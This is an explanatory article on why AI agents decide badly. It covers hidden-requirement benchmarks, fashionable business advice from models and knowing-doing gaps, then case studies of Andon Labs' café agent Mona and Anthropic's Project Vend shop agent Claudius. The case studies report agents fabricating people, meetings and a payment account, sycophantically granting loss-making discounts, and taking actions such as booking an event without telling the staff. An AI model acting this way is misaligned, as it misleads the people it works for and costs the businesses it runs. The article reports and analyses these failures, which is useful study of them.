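A natural remedy is to tell the model to list the necessary conditions before it answers. On the first benchmark, this raised GPT-5.4's strict score by 9 points and Llama 4 Scout's by 6.6. But when Li and colleagues scored the two kinds of prompt separately, they found that Llama's score on the main scenarios had fallen from 67% to 57%, and that all of its gain came from the versions without the requirement.

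On the controlled pairs, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse overall with the same instruction. It still chose correctly when the requirement applied, but it was cautious more often when the requirement didn't apply. Of the 12 combinations of three instructions and four models, only one produced a statistically reliable improvement, of about 4 points.

Researchers also tried telling models to imagine that the most important resource was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 then behaved as though the requirement always applied, and its selectivity fell from 84 points to 53. An owner who tests a new system prompt only on past mistakes would miss this kind of damage. The test should also include some cases where the agent's usual answer was right.

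Stating the actual requirement helped the models that tended to miss it. Llama 4 Scout scored 16 points higher with a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" than with an irrelevant clause of similar length. The strongest models already scored too high to gain much.

### Fashionable advice

Business questions often have no equivalent of the missing car. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, *Harvard Business Review*, 2026) examines the business advice that models give, and uses "trendslop" to mean their tendency to recommend fashionable ideas whatever the circumstances.

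They gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, a choice between two strategies on each of seven questions:

- Should a company explore new markets or exploit its existing business?
- Should it centralize authority or spread it out?
- Should it favour short-term or long-term performance?
- Should it compete with its rivals or collaborate with them?
- Should it pursue radical or incremental innovation?
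- Should it make its product distinctive or compete on cost?
- Should it use technology to replace workers or to support them?

Each model answered each question 50 times. Nearly all the models preferred a distinctive product, support for workers and long-term performance. They differed substantially only on whether to explore new markets or exploit the existing business.

The researchers then ran over 15,000 trials on ChatGPT, changing the prompt by reversing the options, asking for pros and cons, giving the model the role of manager or promising it a reward. Each change shifted the preferences for distinctive products and for supporting workers by less than 2%. On the other five questions, the changes shifted answers by 22% on average, sometimes towards the usual preference and sometimes away from it. Most of that shift came from reversing the options, which made the favoured answer 19%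 less likely.

In about 15,000 more trials, Romasanta and colleagues described the company in varying detail, with examples ranging from a technology startup to a traditional construction firm. The descriptions shifted the share of favoured answers by only 11% on average, again in both directions. An answer can therefore mention the client's industry, size and history and still contain much the same recommendation as any other client would get.

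They attribute the pattern to training text, in which differentiation and collaboration sound admirable while hierarchy and commoditization sound outdated. In *Mean Articulation Machines*, McBride (2026) makes the related argument that models are sensitive to how often patterns occur in their training data. Both accounts are plausible, but the strategy experiment did not vary or inspect the training data. Later training on people's ratings of answers could produce the same preferences if the raters liked optimistic advice.

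### When no answer is correct

A consistent preference is not always an error. Romasanta and colleagues treat an even split between the two options as neutral, but that would be strange advice on some of these questions. Many human advisers would also recommend supporting workers over replacing them if they knew nothing else about the company. The researchers did not have independent experts judge which strategy suited each company, so they cannot say how often the models were wrong.

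Still, the pattern should worry anyone who relies on such advice. Some companies, such as Walmart and Costco, succeed by charging low prices. If a model recommends a distinctive product to nearly every company, some of them must be getting the wrong advice, even if nobody can say which.

The wording may have made the preference look stronger than it is. The researchers called the low-cost option "commoditization" and described it partly as accepting whatever price the market sets. Few managers would find that attractive. A company can have the lowest costs without giving up control of its prices, so replacing the label with "low-cost leadership" would help show whether the models were responding to the strategy or only to its name.

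Forcing a choice also affects the results. When ChatGPT could answer freely, it often recommended both strategies at once, so the forced answers don't fully describe the advice a manager would get in an ordinary conversation. The researchers regard recommending both as a trap because the two strategies can require conflicting abilities, and they may be right about many companies.

The paired method from CORE-100 would make a better test. Suppose one version of the shop sells plain white mugs to cafés that always take the lowest quote, and another sells hand-painted mugs as gifts. A good adviser should favour low costs for the café supplier and distinctive designs for the gift shop. If the agent advises both to "tell the story behind each mug", its advice doesn't depend on the facts that should decide it. The owner can run this test without knowing the best strategy for the real shop.

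### Whether models judge at all

Some researchers argue that the problem extends beyond wrong answers. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' evaluations of news outlets with those of experts and other people. The models often matched the experts, but the paper suggests that they may have relied on word associations and statistical regularities instead of reasoning about each outlet. It uses "epistemia" to mean the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification.

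*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi et al., 2025) argues more generally that a language model's way of generating text is not a form of judgement, even when nobody can tell its output from a person's. According to the paper, human judgement stays connected to a world that can prove it wrong. The paper lists seven differences between human judgement and what a model does: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition and value.

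*Beyond Epistemia* (2026), a reply to this work, agrees that text can now have the form of knowledge without the practices that normally justify it, but rejects the comparison behind this warning. It proposes explaining the change through the wider relationship between technology, signs and human ways of knowing, rather than mainly by contrasting a person's mind with a model's.

A more practical reply is that judgement can be a matter of degree. If judging means responding to relevant facts and ignoring irrelevant ones, researchers can measure it, and the models differ greatly. DeepSeek V4 Pro's selectivity was twice that of Llama 4 Scout. No test result, including this one, could persuade someone who holds that predicting text can never count as judgement.

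The concern about matching outputs is still well founded. GPT-OSS-120B answered the car-wash question correctly because its preference for walking was weak, and only changing the distance revealed this. An agent connected to tools also differs from a model that answers a single question, because a failed order or an angry customer can show that the agent was wrong, if the news reaches its context.

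### Having the information without acting on it

Sometimes the consideration missing from a model's answer appears in its reasoning. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but then chose walking.

Researchers call this a knowing-doing gap. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied and colleagues tested models on noughts and crosses and simple games of chance, and found that they could work out a good move and then play another. The models were also "greedy", meaning they settled too early on whichever action had earned the highest reward so far and left others untried. Using rewards to train the models on their own written reasoning increased exploration and narrowed the gap.

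*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell whether a hidden requirement applied. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B, both open-weight models, but its readings were only weakly related to the models' choices.

The researchers then copied internal activity from a run on a prompt that stated the requirement into a run on a prompt that left it out. This raised the log-odds of the correct answer from 1.4 to 7.8 in Qwen3-14B but made almost no difference in GPT-OSS-20B. So for Qwen3-14B, the copied activity contained something that could change the decision.

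The title's claim that the models "knew" the requirement beforehand is less certain. The prompts with and without the requirement used different words, and a probe can sometimes succeed by detecting such differences. The study's scores for model answers also need caution because a single model assigned them. When Li, Zhang and colleagues gave a different judge the hidden requirement, it rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to versions in which the requirement no longer applied.

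In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in a setting where they could calculate the best action exactly. GPT-OSS-20B moved through a small maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At every step it saw the whole maze and chose to go left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 choices from 200 attempts.

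They used probes to estimate what the model's internal activity contained about its position, the key and the door. They then inferred from its choices how much it valued each possible situation. The belief-action gap is the value that the model gives up by not taking the best action according to those estimates:

gap = highest expected value of any action − expected value of the chosen action

In the shop, the price rise has an expected gain of £400 and the candles have an expected loss of £150. An agent that estimated both correctly and still ordered candles would have a gap of £550. If it wrongly believed that the candles had a 90% chance of selling out, it would expect a £2,550 profit from them. The same order would then have no gap, because the mistake would be in the agent's belief.

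A second quantity measures how much the model loses by being unsure of its situation. The researchers calculated both quantities before the model reasoned, by forcing it to choose immediately, and again afterwards.

| Average over all choices | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Loss from uncertainty about the situation | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.582 |

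Reasoning cut the gap between the model's beliefs and its actions by more than 40%, but the model's position in the maze became harder to read from its internal activity. The improvement therefore did not come from a more precise picture of the maze. In three failures the researchers describe, the model correctly reported, when asked, that a wall blocked the way, but still chose to walk into it.

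The model also tended to settle on an action early. Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose. In a typical case, the preferred action stopped changing about halfway through. When the model explicitly stated its decision in the reasoning, it usually did so hundreds of tokens after that point. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with text from another decision, the forced choice followed the new text. Editing the model's internal activity had much less effect on the choice.

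It is unclear how much of the measured gap is real, because the estimate of what the model values was weak. It predicted only 29% of the model's choices in new situations before reasoning and 45% afterwards, while guessing among four directions would get 25%. If the estimate is wrong, a choice that fits the model's actual values can look like a failure to act on them. Okcu and colleagues also used one small model and one maze layout, and they say their measures do not identify the cause of each failure.

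A real agent's written record can at least help distinguish this failure from a missing fact. If the shop agent mentions the £1,200 in lost orders in its reasoning but cuts support anyway, giving it the figure again will probably do little. The owner could instead have the shop's software hold any such cut until the agent enters both the saving and the loss, and reject the cut if the loss is larger.

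## Decisions made without the facts that mattered

A model makes decisions using only its context and what it learned in training. Giving an agent a figure it lacked may be enough to correct its decision, but repeating one it already had does little.

A model fills gaps in its context with whatever was typical in its training. If nothing in the context describes the kitchen, a model asked to stock a café may well assume it has a stove, because most cafés that serve cooked food do. Its output may not show that this was a guess.

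### Four ways a fact goes missing

Sometimes nobody has written the fact down. Suppose the owner of the invented shop knows that the pottery closes every August but has never recorded it. No search will find it, so the agent can learn it only by asking.

Sometimes the agent could look up a fact but doesn't. For example, it orders more candles without calling its tool for reading the warehouse system's list, which shows 380 in stock.

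A fact can also be in the context at first and drop out later. When a long run no longer fits in the context window, the surrounding software might delete the oldest messages or have a model replace them with a summary. A summary that reads "packaging sorted for spring" records that somebody ordered boxes but not how many.

Finally, a fact can be present and get too little weight. A supplier's email, forty pages up, warns that the gold-rimmed mugs can't go in a dishwasher, and the agent writes "dishwasher safe" on the product page. (The car-wash question is a different case, because its requirement was never in the text.)

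An investigator can tell these cases apart by looking for the fact first in the context at the moment of the decision, then in the full log of the run, and then in the systems the agent's tools could reach.

| Where the fact first turns up | What happened | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| In the context | It got too little weight | Put it beside the decision, or enforce it in software |
| Earlier in the log | It dropped out | Keep it in a record that the agent sees every time |
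| In a system the agent could query | The agent never fetched it | Have software fetch it before the decision |
| Nowhere | Nobody wrote it down | Write it down, or have the agent ask |

### Mona's café

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests agents by giving them real businesses to run. In spring 2026 it put an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. Baristas make and serve the coffee, and Mona handles almost everything else, including hiring and stock.

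The fullest early report is the Associated Press' *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*, from May 2026. Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon's technical staff, told the agency that Mona's instructions were to try to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out operational details by itself, and ask for new tools if it needed them. Mona then arranged electricity and internet, secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers.

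Mona's stock orders were much worse. It ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a tiny café, along with canned tomatoes that no dish used. Some days it bought far too much bread, and other days it missed the bakeries' deadlines and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

By then the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since opening in mid-April, and less than $5,000 remained of its budget of just over $21,000. The Associated Press says much of the money went on one-time setup costs. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, uses the AP as his source but blames needless supplies for the loss of more than three-quarters of the budget. With such setup costs, a new café run by a competent person might also have been short of cash after a month, so the low balance is weaker evidence of bad judgement than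 the gloves are.

### How much forgetting explains

Petersson told the Associated Press that the ordering problems were "likely" due to Mona's limited context window. Once old orders leave the window, Petersson said, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past." Petersson works on the project, so her guess is better informed than most, but the report describes no test of it. The explanation also fits some of the orders much better than others.

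Missing facts don't explain the tomato order. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Andon's account that fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast and Mona tried to solve this by ordering 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. Mona had evidently kept track of the spoilage. It missed that canned tomatoes make a poor sandwich, although this was surely in the model's training text.

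In the first week of stocking the café, Mona also ordered 120 eggs, although there was no stove. Forgotten orders are an unlikely cause that early. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* attributes failures like these to a gap between digital reasoning and physical reality, which is too broad a description to suggest a fix. Perhaps nobody had told Mona what equipment the kitchen had. In that case, a list would probably have prevented the egg order, but no list would have helped with the tomatoes.

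The missed bread deadlines are also hard to explain this way. An agent that forgets its past orders should order again and end up with too much. To miss a deadline, it would have to forget the deadline itself or wrongly believe that it had already ordered. It may also not have been prompted in time. An agent acts only when software runs the model, so if no message or timer triggers a run before the bakery's cut-off, no order goes out.

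The gloves and napkins fit the explanation best, but only if Mona bought them in several orders. The Associated Press gives only totals, which don't show how many orders there were. Forgetting earlier napkin orders can't explain a single order for 6,000, but a wholesaler's pack size or a bad estimate of customer numbers could.

The way Andon builds its agents suggests another possible cause. According to Fortune (2026), each Andon business has a lead agent, with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. Suppose a procurement sub-agent buys 1,000 gloves and reports only that it has "ordered hygiene supplies". The quantity would never enter the lead agent's context. This would look the same as forgetting to the baristas, but a larger context window wouldn't help.

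### From day 1 to day 30

A hypothetical café shows how repeat orders could build up. It uses 40 gloves a day and buys them in cases of 1,000, which arrive the same morning. The agent's messages and tool results add 8,000 tokens a day, and the software keeps only the latest 100,000, or about 12 days. On day 1 and every seventh day, the agent has a checklist item to make sure the café has gloves.

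If there is a stock record, the software puts the current count next to the checklist. Otherwise, the agent has to infer the stock from past orders still in its context.

| Day | Past order visible without a record | Action | Count shown with a record | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Order 1,000 | 0 | Order 1,000 |
| 7 | Day 1 | Wait | 760 | Wait |
| 14 | None | Order 1,000 | 480 | Wait |
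| 21 | Day 14 | Wait | 200 | Order 1,000 |
| 28 | None | Order 1,000 | 920 | Wait |

On day 14 the agent sees a checklist that mentions gloves and no sign that anyone has bought any. It saw the same thing on day 1, so ordering a case is as sensible as it was then. By the end of day 30 it has bought 3,000 gloves and has 1,800 left. The agent with the record has bought 2,000 and has 800 left.

The surplus keeps growing because the first agent buys 1,000 gloves every 14 days while the café uses 560. Doubling the window to about 25 days would make the orders less frequent, but in this example it would leave the café without gloves on days 26 and 27. On day 21 the agent would still see the first order and wait, and it would not check again until day 28. The stock record works at any window size because the count doesn't have to stay in the conversation.

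### A test of the explanation

Andon could test Petersson's explanation with its own logs by recovering the context for each repeat order and checking whether the previous order was still in it. If it was, the window is not the cause. If the repeats come soon after the previous order drops out, as in the table, that supports the explanation.

The stronger test is to rerun the model many times from the same context with the line "12 May: 1,000 gloves delivered" added. A second set of runs should get an irrelevant line of similar length, in case any extra text changes the choice. If Mona reorders in 80 runs out of 100 with the irrelevant line and in 5 with the delivery note, the missing information caused the reorder. If Mona reorders about as often in both sets, the cause is something else.

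How soon old orders drop out also depends on the size of the window. The café's accounts start on 15 March, about eight weeks before the Associated Press report. If the window held a million tokens, Mona would have had to add about 17,500 a day to fill it by then. An agent that reads emails and supplier pages all day could easily do that, and operators often keep much less than the maximum to save money. Without the actual settings, an outsider can't tell whether the oldest orders had dropped out by May.

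### A new model in the same café

By June, Andon had switched Mona from Gemini to GPT-5.5, apparently to compare how the two ran the business. When a reporter for Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) visited, a screen on the wall showed that 18,486 kronor remained of 300,000, a loss of 93.8% since 15 March. (The article converts the starting sum to about $28,000, well above the Associated Press figure.)

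The barista Kajetan Grzelczak said that the agent, Mona, now checked the café's stock down to the box. This should make surplus gloves less likely, but other things still went wrong. Mona booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff. It also scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, though the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes.

Grzelczak also beat Mona at chess. He said Mona gave up after a few moves because it couldn't remember where the pieces were. Several different faults would look like forgetting to the person across the counter. A full context window is an unlikely cause here, because a few chess moves take up very little text. Either the software did not pass the earlier moves to the model, or the model had them and could not work out the position.

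The café was still losing money in November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, Andon spent at least as much on the model's tokens as the café took in.

*Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a second-hand account on the Vietnamese news site Kenh14, reports that Mona noticed over the summer that the café was throwing away unsold pastries. Mona then stopped ordering pastries and fresh food, and kept only a wrapped chocolate ball that lasts at room temperature. The barista Rubel Ali described groups coming in at lunchtime, asking for food and leaving.

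If that account is right, the missing fact may be one that nobody wrote down. The café has a record of discarded buns, because it paid for them and didn't sell them, but it has no record of families who walk out. The agent's records would show waste falling to zero and sales falling too, with nothing to connect them. An overly narrow goal could produce the same ban, so the records alone aren't enough to identify the cause. But a manager who stood at the counter for one lunch hour would have seen the problem, and Mona could have asked the baristas.

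The ban also casts doubt on an earlier example. When the June visitor asked for a cinnamon bun, Grzelczak said that Mona hadn't ordered any. Nextgov/FCW attributed this to forgetting, but it may have been the start of a deliberate policy.

### Instructions that leave things out

Mona's instructions didn't specify how many days of stock to hold or who should hear about a booking. Most instructions are incomplete in this way, since nobody can list every requirement of a job. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the models they tested satisfied about 41% of the requirements that a prompt had left out.

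Those lucky guesses may not survive a change of model or wording. Prompts that left requirements out were about twice as likely to perform worse after such a change, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. An operator can therefore rely for months on a model that happens to follow an unstated rule, then upgrade to one that doesn't. Mona's change of manner may be a mild example. According to Grzelczak, it was relaxed about everything on Gemini, but on GPT-5.5 it asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. If Andon kept the word "easygoing" in the instructions, the two models interpreted it very differently.

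Yang and colleagues found that specifying every requirement did not reliably help, because models have trouble following many instructions at once and some of the instructions conflict. An owner would do better to specify only the requirements that the agent gets wrong and those where a new model's mistakes would do serious damage.

### Facts that arrive one at a time

A model can perform worse when it receives the facts in pieces, even if it eventually gets all of them. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving word problems into small parts. A simulated user then revealed at most one part per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than when the model got the whole instruction at once.

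The researchers also gave the models all the parts as a list in a single message. Performance stayed at about 95% of the original level, so the damage came mainly from spreading the parts over several turns rather than from splitting them. The models tended to guess at missing details early, produce a full answer too soon, and then build on that answer even when later facts contradicted it.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best runs were only about 15% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Reasoning models such as o3 declined about as much as the others.

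The shop owner might ask for a spring order on Monday, mention on Tuesday that the storeroom is half full, and add on Wednesday that the budget is £800. By then the agent may have drafted a £2,000 order and trim it when it should start again. The experiment suggests an easy remedy, which is to start a new run with all three facts in one message. The models date from 2025 or earlier and a program played the user, so the 39% shouldn't be used to predict how current agents will perform.

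### Asking instead of guessing

An agent that lacks a fact can ask for it if it notices the fact is missing. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested this by giving models problems that each lacked exactly one necessary fact and having them pick the question that would supply it. Leading models did well on school mathematics but were right only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. They often picked the wrong question for problems they could solve when given the missing fact, so a model that can do a task may still not recognise what information is missing from it. On the planning problems, they also tended not to answer "not sure" when that was an option.

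Newer models may do better, as OpenAI claims for GPT-6 Astra.

More questions are not always better, because each one takes somebody's time. Asking is worthwhile when

chance that the answer changes the decision × loss avoided > cost of asking

Suppose a question takes three minutes of the owner's time, worth £1.50. If there is a 2% chance that a £40 order of tissue paper is unnecessary, asking saves 80p on average, which is less than the owner's time is worth. If there is a 10% chance that the owner knows something that would prevent a £1,500 loss on candles, asking saves £150 on average. An agent that asks the owner about all 40 of its daily decisions would take up two hours of the owner's day, which defeats the purpose of delegating them.

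The formula's weak point is its first term, the chance of being wrong, which the agent has to estimate for itself. An agent that assumes there is a stove will put that chance near zero and order the eggs without asking. A fixed rule, such as the £500 approval limit, is safer for expensive or irreversible actions. Mona's instructions invited it to ask for new tools, but Petersson's summary includes no fixed rule about checking facts with the staff.

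### When more text makes things worse

Giving the agent every email, every past order and the full product catalogue prevents some omissions, but it also makes the agent more likely to give too little weight to a fact it has.

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a report for the database company Chroma, tested 18 models on inputs of different lengths. In one experiment, the models answered questions about a long chat history, given either the whole history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Both versions contained the answer, but every family of models did better with the short one. Performance also became less reliable as inputs grew longer on very simple tasks, such as copying out repeated words. Newer models have since overtaken these, but a model that accepts a million tokens doesn't necessarily use them well.

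For the glove order, the agent needs the current count, the daily use and the delivery time. Software can show those three numbers beside the checklist and leave the old emails in a searchable archive. The numbers have to be accurate, and a count from a till or a delivery scan is more reliable than the agent's own stock notes. The software also shows only the facts that somebody thought to include. A café that tracks every box of gloves may still have no record of customers who left without buying anything.

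## Habits from training applied in new situations

An agent can have every relevant figure in its context and still act on a habit that worked well in training. For example, doing what people politely ask is usually good behavior for a chat assistant, but an agent that does the same while running a shop can put it out of business.

### When use differs from training

A model is trained on examples that each pair a situation with the best action in it. Distribution shift means that the situations and best actions that come up in use follow a different distribution from those in training. Training reduces the model's average error on the training distribution, which guarantees little about its error in use.

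The distribution has two factors, and either can change:

P(x, a\*) = P(x) × P(a\* | x)

The factor P(x) describes how often each situation comes up. If it changes, the model receives unfamiliar inputs. For example, the invented shop's agent might receive a customs form in an unusual layout. The correct way to fill it in hasn't changed, but the model's training text contained very few forms laid out that way.

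The factor P(a\* | x) describes which action is best once a situation has come up. If it changes, the inputs look familiar but the usual response is now wrong. Suppose a customer writes, "Could I have 20% off, please?" In a chat, granting a polite request is usually right, because the user gets a shorter email or a better recipe and nobody loses anything. But suppose the shop sells the item for $10 and paid $8.50 for it. At 20% off, the customer pays $8.00 and the shop loses 50 cents, where a full-price sale would have earned $1.50. The largest discount that avoids a loss is

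1 − cost / price = 1 − 8.50 / 10 = 15%

A model that grants every polite request has an error rate of 3% in training if granting the request is right in 97 of 100 chats. If a shop that forbids discounts above 15% then uses the model, and 60 of the next 100 polite requests are for larger discounts, the error rate there is at least 60%, although the model has not changed.

The shop agent's input isn't identical to the chat assistant's, because it also contains an instruction to make a profit and perhaps the $8.50. The habit causes trouble when the model responds to the familiar part of the input and gives the rest too little weight. To an observer, this can look much like overlooking a fact.

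### Claudius and the tungsten cubes

*Project Vend* is probably the best-known case of an agent that seemed too obliging for its job. For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the startup behind the Stockholm café, had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7.

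According to its system prompt, Claudius owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking it with popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt also included the machine's capacity and the fact that Claudius was a digital agent, which could hire Andon's staff by the hour for physical work. The published excerpt contains no minimum margin or rule about discounts. Claudius could search the web, email suppliers (Andon's staff secretly played the wholesaler), keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

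It did parts of the job well. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, set up a pre-order service when an employee suggested one, and turned down requests for harmful substances.

An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense and expensive metal. Others wanted one too, and Claudius began taking orders for what it called "specialty metal items". It quoted prices without researching them and sold some items for less than they cost. Anthropic attributes the shop's steepest loss to a large purchase of metal cubes that Claudius then priced below cost. Futurism's *Bot Business Owner* cites reporting by Gideon Lewis-Kraus of The New Yorker that a tungsten fire sale cut the shop's net worth by 17% in one day.

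Customers also talked Claudius into discount codes, and it let many others use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced a plan to end the codes, but it was offering them again within days. If all staff had used the discount, customers would have paid about 75% of the list price on average, so Claudius would have had to set list prices about a third above cost to break even.

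Yet Claudius missed chances to make money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It kept selling Coke Zero for $3 after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free in the neighboring staff fridge. For a time it also told customers to send money to a payment account it had made up.

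On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, but nobody named Sarah worked there. When an Andon employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It later claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional home of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

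The date was 1 April, and Claudius used this to explain why it had believed it was human. Its notes described a meeting at which security staff said somebody had modified it to believe this as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place, but Claudius then returned to normal. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode. Training text may have contributed, since nearly all the people it describes owning shops and signing contracts are human, but nobody has tested that idea.

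The Decoder describes Anthropic's chart of the shop's net worth from 13 March to 17 April 2025. According to Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly*, Claudius started with $1,000 and finished with less than $800.

### How much agreeableness explains

Anthropic speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests immediately. This would explain the discounts well, but it is a poor explanation for some of the other mistakes.

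| What Claudius did | Would a habit of agreeing explain it? | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gave discounts and free items | Yes | No rule told it when to stop |
| Sold tungsten cubes below cost | Partly | It had not checked what they cost |
| Brought back the discounts | Yes | Its plan to end them had left the context |
| Passed up $100 for Irn-Bru | No | It never compared the offer with the $15 price |
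| Made up a payment account | No | It filled a gap with plausible text |

The Irn-Bru reply is the clearest evidence against a single explanation, because saying yes would have pleased the customer and made the shop $85. Why the discounts returned is also uncertain, because the shop's full history was too long for the context window and Claudius relied on its own notes. Anthropic describes learning and memory as substantial problems in this phase.

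### The second phase

In December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported on a second phase, in which the shop did much better. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had a web browser, reminders, software for tracking customers and orders, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering anything. The inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a product request, so its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer. Weeks with a loss became rare, and Claudius opened branches in New York and London.

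Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets. Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. After that, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items.

But Seymour Cash was not strict. It denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The shop loses all the revenue from a sale when it gives a refund or store credit, but only part of it when it gives a discount. Someone who tracked only the discounts would have concluded that the manager had fixed the problem. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite its manager, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

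Claudius also still accepted what people told it. An employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted to name the manager "Big Dawg", and then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius announced that Mihir was the new chief executive. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Both agents were also ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

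Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal journalists try to outwit the system in their newsroom. Futurism's *King Claudius* reports that the team shut down that shop after three weeks.

### What the two phases tested

Anthropic did not test any of its explanations separately. Between the phases, it changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the management, and it kept adjusting them. The customers' behavior changed too, because Anthropic's staff began to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Any of these changes could account for some of the improvement.

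Anthropic ranks the compulsory procedures among its most effective changes and credits better prompts with reducing unwise discounts. The people who drew these conclusions had watched the shop for months, but had no second shop without the procedures for comparison. The figures for the manager agent are somewhat better evidence because they compare counts before and after it was introduced, but other changes could also have affected those counts.

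The company is even more cautious about the role of training, and only "suspects" that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful. Showing the model its costs and requiring it to do research could have stopped the below-cost sales even if it remained just as inclined to agree.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines at several companies, run by agents built on six models. Andon calls all its agents very sycophantic, meaning that they agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy or their task. Andon also thought it was often obvious that developers had trained the models to be helpful chatbots.

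Its most expensive example is a "Happy Hour" in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold everything for $1. One customer bought $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 with that credit. Another ordered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When someone asked whether the prices were sustainable, the agent calculated that it had sold goods costing about $493,000 for $40. It asked Andon for guidance and later cancelled the orders.

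Agreeing with customers was only one influence here. A customer had asked the agent to put scores for "trust" and "business" in every message, and Andon notes that it seemed to put raising those scores ahead of profit. Andon also takes the Cybertruck as a sign of poor general judgement. Most of the agent's customers worked at technology companies and enjoyed tricking the machines, so ordinary customers would probably have done less damage.

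Andon observed, without a controlled test, that reminding an agent of its profit goal often put it back on track. If the observation holds up, it suggests that the goal was available to the agent all along but had too little influence compared with a stream of friendly requests.

### A word traced to a reward

OpenAI has traced a strange habit, mentioning goblins, back to training in much more detail, though the habit was only a figure of speech. According to *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026), the company noticed it in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included in the check of those complaints. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

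The numbers still seemed harmless, but the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. Gizmodo reports that some users found goblins in "almost every conversation".

OpenAI's next step was to find out where the word occurred. At the time, ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one of these, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension through its language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses shows how unusual that is:

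(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. If an internet fashion had caused the mentions, they would have been spread more evenly across responses. But the concentration doesn't prove that training was responsible, because a prompt that asks for playfulness could produce goblins by itself.

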